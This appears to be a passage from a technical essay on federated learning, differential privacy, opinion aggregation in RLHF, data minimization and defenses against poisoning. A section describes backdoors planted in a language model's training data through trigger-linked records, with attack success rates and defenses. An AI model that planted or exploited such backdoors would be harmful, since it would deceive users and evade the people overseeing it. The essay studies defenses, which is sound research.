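Survey organizations, hospitals or governments may be unwilling to hand over records of what people think. With federated learning, they can train a shared model without doing so. Keeping the records where they are does not by itself change the opinions the model learns. But a federated system also needs rules for which organizations take part, how long each one trains and how much weight each one gets, and those rules can change the model's opinions even when nobody adds noise for privacy.

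### When federated and pooled training agree

Suppose holder k has nₖ of the n records, and Fₖ(w) is the average loss on those records of a model with parameters w. The average loss on all the records together is

F(w) = Σ (nₖ/n) · Fₖ(w).

The gradient of F is therefore the same weighted average of the holders' gradients. If every holder takes one step of size η on all its records, and the server weights the resulting models by nₖ/n, the new parameters are

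Σ (nₖ/n) · (w − η∇Fₖ(w)) = w − η∇F(w).

This is exactly equivalent to one step of training on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues derived federated averaging from this equivalence by letting data holders take more steps between averages, which reduces communication.

For example, suppose group A holds 900 answers to a yes-or-no question, 80% of them "yes", and group B holds 100 answers, 20% of them "yes". The model has one parameter, its predicted share of "yes" answers, and its loss is half the squared error. It starts at 50% with a learning rate of η = 0.1. One step on group A's data moves it to 53%, and one step on group B's data moves it to 47%. The average, weighted by the number of answers, is 52.4%. In the pooled data, 74% of answers are "yes", and one step from 50% also ends at 52.4%. After many rounds, both methods settle at 74%.

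### What breaks the equivalence

Changing one rule at a time in this example moves the point where the prediction settles.

| Rule | Final share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| One full step each, weighted by data size | 74.0% |
| One pass through the data each, one answer at a time | 79.3% |
| Group B misses half the rounds | 77.0% on average |
| Equal weight for each group | 50.0% |
| One full step each, with updates clipped to 0.01 | 78.9% |

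In the second row, group A takes 900 small steps per round and group B takes 100, so group A's model moves further before the server averages the models. The server then also gives group A nine times the weight. *FedShuffle* (2022) shows that when holders make equal numbers of passes through unequal amounts of data, federated averaging in effect weights each holder by the square of its data size, here 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. When holders have equal amounts of data but take different numbers of steps, each holder's weight is proportional to its number of steps, according to *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020). A developer can avoid this by having every holder take the same number of steps.

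Even if every group trains for the same number of steps, averaging their models may not match training on the pooled data. Suppose two groups of equal size answer "yes" 50% and 95% of the time, and the model has one parameter, a score that the logistic function converts to a probability. If each group trains until its copy fits its own answers, the scores are 0 and 2.94. Their average, 1.47, corresponds to 81%, but the share of "yes" answers in the pooled data is 72.5%. The more lopsided opinion gains influence because its score is further from zero. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) traces this kind of bias to the differences between data holders and the number of local steps. It also finds a second bias, caused by the randomness of small batches, that can appear even when all holders have the same kind of data.

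Equal weighting may be deliberate. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that weighting by data size can favor heavy users of a product, but that unweighted averaging can make a model worse on certain devices.

Clipping is the only privacy measure among the changes in the table. As in the earlier examples, it reduces the influence of the group that the model fits worst, here group B. The resulting prediction, 78.9%, is almost the same as the 79.3% from uneven local training, so an auditor who saw only the final prediction could not tell which of the two had reduced group B's influence. Noise would make the prediction fluctuate without favoring either group, and it would fluctuate less with more data holders. Noise with a standard deviation of 7 times the clipping limit C shrinks to about 0.001 C when the server averages over 6,500 phones, but only to 0.7 C over ten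 countries.

Experiments on real data also suggest that federated training can change a model even when no privacy noise is added. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) gave 1,000 census records to each of 51 parties, one for each US state and Puerto Rico. In a separate test, they split celebrity photographs at random among parties. They measured how often the model gave a positive prediction to people with the same true outcome, and reported the largest difference between groups.

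| Task and groups | Each party alone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Age from photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |
| Public health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

Chang and Shokri conclude that the federated algorithm itself adds bias. This fits the first three rows but not the last two, and the pooled result for income by sex varied more between runs than it differed from the federated result. Still, pooled and federated training had nearly equal accuracy on income (78.7% and 78.5%), so a generally weaker model doesn't explain the difference in bias. Uneven participation doesn't explain it either, because every party took part in every round. Joining tended to give parties a fairer model if their own was biased, and a less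 fair one if their own had little bias.

### PluralLLM

Opinion surveys are a more direct test, because they record how different populations answer the same question. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a small neural network on the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, with each population group as one holder. Given a new question and a few of a group's answers to other questions, the network predicts what share of the group will choose each option. They trained it on 60% of the groups and tested it on the other 40%.

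This design largely avoids the problem of averaging opinions. The sample answers indicate the group, so the network can predict 80% for one group and 20% for another. A shared model without this information has to make the same prediction for every group. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) found that when groups of equal size had conflicting preferences, a single federated reward model did no better than guessing. After each data holder adapted its copy with a few local training steps, the adapted copies did better than centralized training, including separate centralized models for each group.

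PluralLLM's federated version scored about 4% higher than a centralized one on similarity to the unseen groups' answers, and the two versions' scores were about equally even across groups. The federated version converged in 46% fewer rounds (634 versus 1,180), but it did more training in total because each round included six passes through a group's data, compared with one in the centralized version. The centralized version also updated the network one group at a time instead of pooling the groups' data. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that keeping data local improves opinion prediction, though it suggests that federated training need not harm it.

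### Combining the scores of groups that disagree

The same researchers then used this predictor to train language models by reinforcement learning. The procedure has four steps:

1. The server's language model answers a survey question by giving each option a probability or by ranking the options.
2. The server sends this answer to every group.
3. Each group uses its own data and the PluralLLM predictor to estimate how its members would answer, and returns a score for how close the model came.
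4. The server combines the scores into one reward and updates the language model.

The groups do not train the language model themselves, so uneven local training cannot affect it at this stage. The rule in step 4 matters more, because the prompt refers to what "a typical group" would choose without naming a group, so the model has to find one answer for all of them.

Suppose the shares of people who would answer "yes" in three countries are 80%, 70% and 20%. The server compares two proposed shares, and each proposal's score for a country is 1 minus the distance between the proposed share and that country's actual share.

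| Proposed share of "yes" | Country 1 (80%) | Country 2 (70%) | Country 3 (20%) | Average score | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.7 |

The average rule selects 70%, and the minimum rule, which counts only the least satisfied country, selects 50%. If countries' scores fell with the square of the distance, the best possible answer under the average rule would be 57%, the mean of the three shares, instead of 70%, their median.

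The adaptive rule also considers how well the model has served each group so far. The server keeps a running average h of each group's scores and computes

weight α = exp((1 − h)/0.1), divided by the sum of this quantity over all groups,

reward = log of the average of exp(α · score) over all groups.

If the three countries' past averages are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.60, their weights are 0.07, 0.07 and 0.86. The reward is then 0.20 for the first answer and 0.27 for the second, so the rule selects 50%, as the minimum rule does. The worst-served country has the most influence whenever past averages differ, although the others keep some. If the past averages are equal, the rewards are 0.27 and 0.24, and the rule selects 70%. The formula then slightly favors countries that are already satisfied, because the exponential grows faster at high scores.

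The server uses the adaptive rule only when the groups' scores are uneven. It measures evenness with a fairness index, 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. The index is 1 when all groups give the same score. The later of the two papers uses a threshold of 0.99, above which the server takes the plain average. In the example, the index averages 0.96 for the two answers, so the server uses the adaptive rule.

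### Results for average and worst-served groups

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared the average, minimum and adaptive rules, and a rule that counts only the most satisfied group. They trained the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 2,554 Pew questions, treating each country as one group, and tried six ways of scoring answers.

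Most differences between the rules were small. The average, minimum and adaptive rules all had an average error of 0.05 and a worst-country error of 0.06 when the score measured how much probability the model would have to move, and how far, to match a country's answers. On the ranking task, the Borda score gives credit for each option in the right position, with more credit for higher positions.

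| Rule, ranking task | Average Borda score | Worst country |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The paper's discussion says the adaptive rule had the best score for the worst-served group, at 0.61, but the results table lists 0.61 as the average score. Plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country. The researchers acknowledge that these survey questions may involve less conflict than other data, which would explain why the rules differ so little.

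Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raised the fairness threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 to keep the adaptive rule active for longer. They also extended the tests to OpinionQA, a US survey with groups defined by religion, party, income and other traits, and to two more models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. Each cell of the table gives the average score across groups, followed by the score of the worst-served group.

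| Survey, task and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, probabilities, Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, ranking, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, ranking, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| US groups, probabilities, Gemma | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
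| US groups, ranking, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 28% for the worst-served group comes from the second row, where the score was 0.359 with the average rule and 0.461 with APPA. Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst-served country before any of this training, so APPA's gain over the original model was only 6%. Much of the 28% comes from the average rule lowering the worst-served score, which APPA avoided.

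APPA sometimes raised scores for some groups while lowering them for others. When Gemma ranked answers for US groups, the worst-served group scored 0.006 higher than under plain averaging, but the average across groups fell by 0.015. A simpler model, fine-tuned only on the most common answer to each question, scored slightly higher for its worst-served group (0.318). All these scores are low, since a random ranking of four options would get 0.25 on average. In several settings, some groups scored higher under plain averaging than under APPA, even though APPA had the higher overall average.

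APPA's higher average is surprising because the average rule trains the model to maximize the average score. If training worked equally well under every rule, the average rule should have the highest average, but APPA did in most of these comparisons. The results therefore partly reflect how well each training run went. With Qwen on the country questions, reinforcement learning with the average rule slightly lowered the average score, from 0.730 to 0.726.

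### Whose opinions count, and what the scores reveal

Both language-model experiments use PluralLLM's predictions for training and testing, because many countries lack survey answers to some questions. If PluralLLM predicts a small group's opinions incorrectly, a model can score well by repeating the error. Comparing the trained models with survey answers withheld from PluralLLM would reveal this.

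Each group also counts as one holder, so a country of five million has the same weight as one of a billion. The US groups overlap, so a Protestant Republican man counts in at least three of them. Dissent within a country appears only as a percentage in its predicted answers. These choices determine which opinions prevail, but they do not concern privacy.

None of the three papers gives a DP guarantee, and the scores can reveal a group's answers. If the model assigns 0% to "yes" on a question with two ordered options and a country returns a distance-based score of 0.38, the server can infer that the country's predicted share of "yes" is 62%. Revealing this may harm a group as small as one clinic's patients, though it may be harmless for a whole country.

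A DP guarantee for each group would have to hide whether that group took part, which conflicts with the goal of making its opinions count. Protecting individual respondents is more practical. In a group of 1,000, changing one person's answer to a question moves the share of "yes" answers by 0.1 percentage points, and the standard amount of noise for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. In a group of 50, the standard deviation is about 2.8 points. If each person answers 100 questions and the total ε stays at 1, simple accounting requires 100 times as much noise, which is about 14 points for the larger group and 280 for the smaller one, making the smaller group's answers unusable.

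Such noise would probably affect the minimum and adaptive rules more than the average rule, which dilutes an error in one group's score. The minimum rule could respond to a small group's score that is low only by chance, and the adaptive rule could keep responding to it for as long as the error stayed in its history.

### Google's keyboard models

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, combines federated learning with a formal DP guarantee. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that suggest the next word or rank possible words as a person types. Google trains a separate model for each combination of language and country. The training resembles DP-FedAvg, but the noise is correlated between rounds, which allows a guarantee without random sampling of phones. Each round uses at least 6,500 phones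 and a noise multiplier of 7.

The guarantee covers all the data on one device. For the seven models that rank words, ε is between 5.13 and 9.56, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For the next-word models, Xu and colleagues report ρ, the single parameter of a related definition, zero-concentrated DP. The formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)) converts ρ to an upper limit on ε, which ranges from about 5 to 15.

Small language communities tend to get weaker protection, as the two Portuguese next-word models illustrate.

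| | Brazil | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of phones | 16.6 million | 0.83 million |
| Training rounds | 3,600 | 530 |
| Most rounds that one phone joined | 3 | 8 |
| ρ | 0.45 | 1.86 |
| Converted ε | 6.9 | 15 |

Both models used the same noise multiplier and the same minimum number of phones per round. Because there were fewer Portuguese phones, the system had to use each one more often, which weakened the smaller group's privacy. In the image experiments, where ε was fixed, the smaller group lost accuracy instead.

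On average, private training had little effect on typing. In live tests in the US, Brazil and India, next-word accuracy rose by 0.1% to 0.4% when private models replaced ordinary neural networks. Pretraining on public web text may have made up for some of the accuracy lost to the noise. But an average can hide a change in vocabulary, as it did in the earlier experiment with Reddit posts. During training, Google measured accuracy only on words already in the model's vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 30,000 words.

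A separate Google project looked for common words missing from that vocabulary. In *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues collected randomized reports from 15 million US phones about how such words begin. The server kept the most common beginnings and used further reports to extend them one character at a time. The privacy guarantee is ε = 0.315 for each contributed word, but one person could contribute up to 60 words, so the protection for all of a person's words together is much weaker.

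The words Sun and colleagues found accounted for 16.8% of all uses of missing words. They included "srry" and "yayyy" and the Spanish words "quede" and "tiene", so the method can pick up informal and bilingual writing when it is common enough. A word that people contributed fewer than 45 times had at most a 5% chance of appearing in the results. Besides noise, the way words are selected and searched for also affects coverage. In a preliminary test on known rare words, choosing which of a person's words to report at random, instead of taking the most frequent ones, raised coverage from 77.1% to 83.1% at the same ε. Searching in two passes raised it to 92.1%. Sun and colleagues leave languages with fewer users to future work and do not report coverage by dialect.

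Participation also affects whose language the models learn. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 38 days of training a Japanese model with the older system, 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to take part. In Google's new system, phones upload encrypted training data to secure server hardware, which runs only programs that outsiders can inspect. The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in six days and used them all equally. Google still calls this federated learning, although the training data now leave the phone.

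For English, the new system reduced ρ from 0.641 to 0.215, with no clear change in typing speed or in how often people corrected words. The stronger privacy guarantee came with broader participation, so a developer could not attribute differences between the two models' vocabularies to privacy alone. Daly and colleagues do not report results for rare words or dialects.

### Separating privacy from the choice of weights

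The survey experiments added no privacy noise, so noise cannot explain any of the differences between rules. Those differences come from how the server combined scores, how it measured agreement, and how well each run trained. In Gboard, clipping and noise may suppress rare words, but the published tests do not separate this effect from those of participation, pretraining or the fixed vocabulary. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, also makes it harder to find out whose language is missing.

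A developer could test whether weighting or privacy protection makes a model lose a dialect by training four models on the same phones' data. Two models would weight each phone by how much text it holds, and two would weight all phones equally. One model in each pair would be trained with clipping and noise. Every phone would need to take part equally often and take the same number of local steps. If the dialect disappeared under only one weighting even without clipping and noise, the weighting would be responsible. Clipping and noise would be the cause if the dialect disappeared under both weightings, but only in the models trained with them.

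## Poisoned training data and adversarial inputs

The experiments so far assume that everyone who supplies data or uses a model is honest. In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful records to the training data, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger. An attacker can also create an adversarial example by altering an input while the model is in use, such as by making a change to an image that a person wouldn't notice but that changes a classifier's answer.

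Differential privacy (DP) limits how much training records can change a model, so it should help against poisoning. It doesn't guarantee resistance to adversarial examples, because its definition compares models trained on different data sets, not one model's responses to different inputs.

### How many harmful records the guarantee can withstand

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a limit on what an attacker can achieve. By group privacy, and leaving δ aside, k harmful records multiply the probability of any outcome by a factor between e^(−kε) and e^(kε). Suppose a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's preferred answer with probability s. With k harmful records, the new probability sₖ must satisfy

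sₖ ≤ e^(kε) · s and 1 − sₖ ≥ e^(−kε) · (1 − s).

The first inequality limits how fast success can grow, and the second limits how fast failure can disappear. If s is 2%, the highest success rates that the two inequalities allow are:

| Harmful records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 5.4% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 40% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 40% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
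| 67 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Changing five records at ε = 1, or one record at ε = 8, is enough to make the guarantee almost worthless. Ma and colleagues also state the limit in terms of the attacker's expected cost, which measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. To reduce this cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records, so reducing it by a factor of 1,000 at ε = 1 takes at least seven. The protection is even weaker if δ is positive, because the attacker may be able to reduce the cost to zero.

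These limits describe the worst case. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner and succeeded when they could change enough records. Even then, the attacks did less damage than the theory allows, so DP seemed to protect better than its guarantee implies.

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) applies the same reasoning to user-level DP, where k is the number of malicious participants. An attacker with one phone therefore counts as one participant, no matter how many false messages the phone holds.

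### A planted rule in a language model

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested how well DP-SGD suppresses a backdoor in Llama 3.2 3B, a three-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Between 6 and 3,367 of the 67,349 training records supported a planted rule that tied a trigger to a particular answer. The table shows how often the trigger produced that answer, averaged over five runs.

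| Records supporting the rule | Ordinary training | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 harmful records, the ordinary model followed the planted rule almost every time and the private models almost never did. With 673 records, the private models followed it about half the time, and with 3,367 they were as vulnerable as the ordinary one. An ordinary model trained on clean data classified 95.8% of normal reviews correctly. Private training reduced that accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1.

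Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to group privacy. This explanation fits the direction of the results but not their size. At ε = 1, the formula allows 67 records to multiply a probability by e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹, so it cannot explain why the rule failed. The results also barely depend on ε. By the formula, raising ε from 1 to 8 should cut the number of records the model can withstand to an eighth, but the success rates at 673 records differed by only 4.5 points.

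Something both private models shared, possibly clipping, probably explains most of why they did not learn the rule from 67 records. The experiment did not test clipping without noise, or an ordinary model with the same accuracy as the private ones. An ordinary model whose training stopped at 90% accuracy might also have failed to learn the rule.

In a parallel experiment, Waheed and colleagues tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place to a language model. It held the attack's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every number of harmful records and lowered accuracy by about two points. With 67 records, DP-SGD at ε = 8 did better than the filter at about the same accuracy, but with 673 or more the filter did far better. Unlike DP-SGD, ONION has to detect the trigger, so it may miss one that looks natural.

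### Clipping, and cases where privacy makes poisoning worse

A 2020 study by Hong and colleagues supports the idea that clipping matters most. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) summarizes the study as showing that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are longer than those of clean records and point in different directions. Clipping removes the extra length, and noise blurs the difference in direction. According to Waheed and colleagues, Hong's group attributed the benefit to clipping alone and found that the useful settings had an ε too large for any meaningful guarantee.

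If so, a developer who cares only about poisoning could clip gradients and add little or no noise. This might preserve more accuracy, but it would give up the privacy guarantee. Clipping would also still limit how much the model learns from small groups whose gradients are large for reasons unrelated to poisoning, as it did in the image experiments.

Private training can also increase the damage from poisoning. Waheed and colleagues cite work by Jagielski and Oprea (2021) in which private models were sometimes more susceptible to poisoning than ordinary ones. The reason given is that privacy and poisoning reduce accuracy on the same records. A private model may already perform poorly on a small group, so an attacker needs to do less to make it fail there.

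The two findings need not conflict, since the attacks have different goals. Clipping and noise hinder an attacker who wants to teach the model a new rule, but they may help one who wants to damage what it knows about a rare group. Both studies used small networks or simpler models, so it is unclear how large either effect would be in a language model.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction. The group privacy formula provides only a weak one. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter certificates by analyzing DP-SGD itself. The procedure is roughly as follows:

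1. Train many models on the same data, each with fresh random batches and noise.
2. Give all of them the same test input and count their answers.
3. Use the counts to compute a cautious estimate of how likely the most common answer is.
4. Calculate how far adding or removing R training records could lower this probability. If the answer must still come first, it is certified for R records.

According to the paper, DP-SGD with enough noise and small enough batches behaves almost like a single addition of Gaussian noise. R records can then shift the outcome by at most about R · √T · q/σ standard deviations, the same signal-to-noise ratio used earlier for rare facts. One of the paper's experiments used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, σ = 3 and eight passes through the data, or about 3,125 steps. With these settings, each record can shift the outcome by at most about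 0.048 standard deviations.

If 99% of the models give the same answer, that answer is 2.33 standard deviations away from a tie, so no set of 48 records can overturn it. If 90% agree, the limit is 26 records. This training corresponds to an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With those values, the general group privacy formula would certify only about 25 records in the 99% case.

The certificate covers the majority vote of many models, so it doesn't apply to a single model released on its own. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. The paper also corrects a 2023 certificate for DP-SGD, which wrongly assumed that several records together could shift a training step no further than one record could. Claims based on that earlier analysis were therefore too optimistic.

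In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the training data and adds a trigger to the test input. To defend against both, the paper combines DP-SGD with random noise on the test image. It certifies predictions against a limited number of changed training records together with a small change to the image.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify models against poisoning without private training. They train each model on a small random sample of the data, so most samples contain few poisoned records, and they add noise to the images. When the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, the method certified a correct answer for over 45% of test images against an attacker who could slightly alter 2% of the training images and the test image. An earlier method certified none at that poisoning level.

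That is progress, but a program that always answers "one" would be right about half the time, and poisoning could not change its answer. The method also involved training 10,000 models for the digit tasks, which would be infeasible with a large language model.

### Harmful rules and valuable ones

A certificate against 48 records applies to any 48 records, including accurate ones. If 99% of the models give a wrong answer about a rare disease, 48 accurate case reports cannot correct the majority vote. A better analysis of the algorithm cannot keep the protection and remove this limitation, because both follow from the same guarantee.

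Deep Partition Aggregation, another defense, has the same effect as DP. It splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. With 100 models, five records can affect at most five votes, whether they are harmful or describe a local custom. The other models will therefore outvote any that learn the custom.

Private training without a certificate has the same problem, though less strictly. In the Llama experiment, it almost entirely suppressed a planted rule supported by 67 records. Waheed and colleagues did not include a useful rule with 67 records, so it is unknown whether private training would have suppressed that too. The planted rule should be harder to learn than a fact about an otherwise unmentioned subject, because it conflicts with what the rest of the data teach about the same sentences. But it should be easier to learn than a real custom in one respect,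 because its trigger was the same each time, while people describe a custom in many different words. A direct test would add a harmless rule with the same number of records to the same training data and measure how much of each rule the private model learns.

Attackers can also defeat the protection by adding more copies, such as 3,367 false records instead of 67. A small community, such as a village with 67 true descriptions of its customs, can't produce thousands more. User-level DP makes copying harder if each new user account takes the attacker money or effort to create, but it also limits the influence of a village elder who contributes many descriptions.

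A developer needs outside information, such as where a record came from, to treat the two kinds of rule differently, just as with valid rare examples and errors. If the developer trains without DP on verified public sources, as suggested earlier for rare norms, an attacker would have to get false records past the verification.

### Inputs altered at the time of use

Early experiments suggested that private training makes models easier to fool with altered inputs. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) attributes this to clipping and noise, which slow training and make the boundaries between classes less smooth.

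*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the noise that builds up in the parameters makes the network sensitive to input patterns unrelated to the correct answer. In the paper's model, the resulting error under attack is proportional to √T · d · σ, where d is the number of input values and σ here is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter update.

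The number of inputs matters because the effects of small changes to each one can add up. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose the noise has left a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the weight of each value. If an attacker changes every value by 2/255 of its range in the direction of its weight's error, the effects add up to about 0.19. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically add up to only 0.004.

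In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) argue that the early results came from poor settings. They trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, using features from a network pretrained on public images. At ε = 2, raising the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 increased accuracy on unaltered images from 89.5% to 92.7%, but reduced accuracy on attacked images from 81.0% to 27.0%. The learning rate does not affect ε, so the models were equally private.

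The next table compares private and ordinary models under two ways of choosing the settings. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 or 4/255. The last two rows show models trained on attacked images (adversarial training).

| Model and settings | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private (ε = 2), chosen for accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, chosen for accuracy | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% |
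| Private (ε = 2), chosen for robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary, chosen for robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% |
| Private (ε = 2), adversarial training | 90.5% | 83.8% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 93.4% | 89.1% | 83.1% |

Privacy makes a model much less robust when researchers choose settings for ordinary accuracy, as most do, but more robust when they choose settings for robustness. That advantage came with 4.6 points less accuracy on unaltered images, and ordinary adversarial training beat the private model on all three measures. Against a second type of attack, which limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the private model tuned for robustness did about as well as ordinary adversarial training, with 72.0% against 71.2% at a medium strength.

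Bu and Zhang attribute the possible benefit to clipping. In their theoretical model, one class forms a tight cluster and the other is spread out. The best boundary for attacked inputs leaves extra room around the tight cluster and misclassifies more of the spread-out class. In ordinary training, the large gradients from those errors push the boundary back. A small clipping limit gives all gradients the same length, so the boundary can stay where it is. Clipping again reduces the influence of hard examples, but here that can help. The proof covers only a linear classifier in which training adjusts a single number, and it holds only if the boundary moves in the right direction by a suitable amount.

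Their tests on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, are less favorable. This time they trained all layers of the networks and did not tune carefully for robustness. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255, a standard image network classified about 1% of images correctly, whether or not it was trained with privacy. Under the attack that limits the total change, the ordinary network had 66.9% accuracy and the private ones had 47.0% to 57.4%, although part of this gap existed before the attack.

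The theory of accumulated noise is compatible with the CIFAR-10 results. A higher learning rate multiplies the noise that each step adds to the parameters, which fits the drop from 81.0% to 27.0%. Noise cannot be the only cause, because the ordinary model also became less robust at higher learning rates, falling from 79.6% to 41.8%. A linear classifier on fixed features also has far fewer parameters for noise to disturb than a network that trains every layer.

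The term "certified robustness" can cause confusion because some certificates against altered inputs also use the mathematics of DP. They limit the influence of each pixel, not each training record, and add noise to the input when the model makes a prediction. Such a certificate gives no privacy to the people in the training data, and training a model with DP-SGD doesn't automatically provide one.

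## Removing personal data before training

Data minimization changes the data before training starts, whereas the methods in the previous sections change how training uses the data. A developer can drop records, fields, names, repeated passages or whole websites, and each choice removes a different part of what people wrote.

### The legal principle

Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes for which it is processed. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organizations to identify the minimum personal data they need and hold no more.

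*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) explains the three requirements. Data are adequate if there are enough of them for the purpose, which can mean collecting more about an underrepresented group. They are relevant if they bear on the purpose, and limited if no smaller set would give similarly robust results. The purpose must also be specific. For example, "improving user experience" is generally too vague.

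These requirements are hard to apply to a general language model, which may draft a letter for one user and explain a diagnosis to another. Nearly every page helps a little with predicting text, so no data is unnecessary for that purpose, but almost all of it is unnecessary for translating menus. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) issued an opinion on AI models at the request of the Irish regulator, but it did not settle this question. *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists the compatibility of purposes among the topics the opinion leaves out.

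Unlike differential privacy, data minimization removes a detail no matter how often it appears, but only if the developer finds it. If a filter for health information misses the one web page that mentions a private person's illness, ordinary training does not limit that page's influence on the model.

### Fewer records

Biega and colleagues tested how many film ratings a recommender system needs from each person. They used ratings from about 2,500 users in MovieLens, a public dataset. The system kept every rating from 70% of the users and only a few from each of the others. It then predicted ratings that the researchers had set aside for testing. The table shows the average prediction error when the system kept a random selection of the other users' ratings. Ratings run from 0.5 to 5.

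| Ratings kept per user | Share withheld | Error, nearest neighbors | Error, matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |

The nearest-neighbor method predicts a person's rating from similar users' ratings. Matrix factorization represents each user and film as a short list of numbers learned from all the ratings. Withholding 90% of a person's ratings raised the error of matrix factorization by only 0.025.

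That figure probably makes minimization look easier than it is. The system still had complete data from most users, and 61% of their ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, which makes them easy to guess. Matrix factorization also ranked films as well with one rating per person as with all of them (0.793 in both cases, where 1 is a perfect ranking). It may have been recommending much the same films to everyone, in which case personal data added little.

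A small average loss can also include large losses for some people. An average of 0.025 could mean that everyone loses 0.025, or that nine people in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses 0.25. Biega and colleagues found that the overall spread of errors barely changed, but some users' predictions became much worse. The change in error varied most among people who had rated few films or whose ratings resembled few other people's. But six user characteristics together explained at most 10% of the variation for nearest neighbors and 40% for matrix factorization, so the researchers could not reliably predict whose predictions would get worse.

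They consider it plausible that minimization harms marginalized groups, whose members might have to reveal more to get equally good service, but they did not compare demographic groups. A developer can delete less data if the legal standard requires preserving quality for every user rather than on average.

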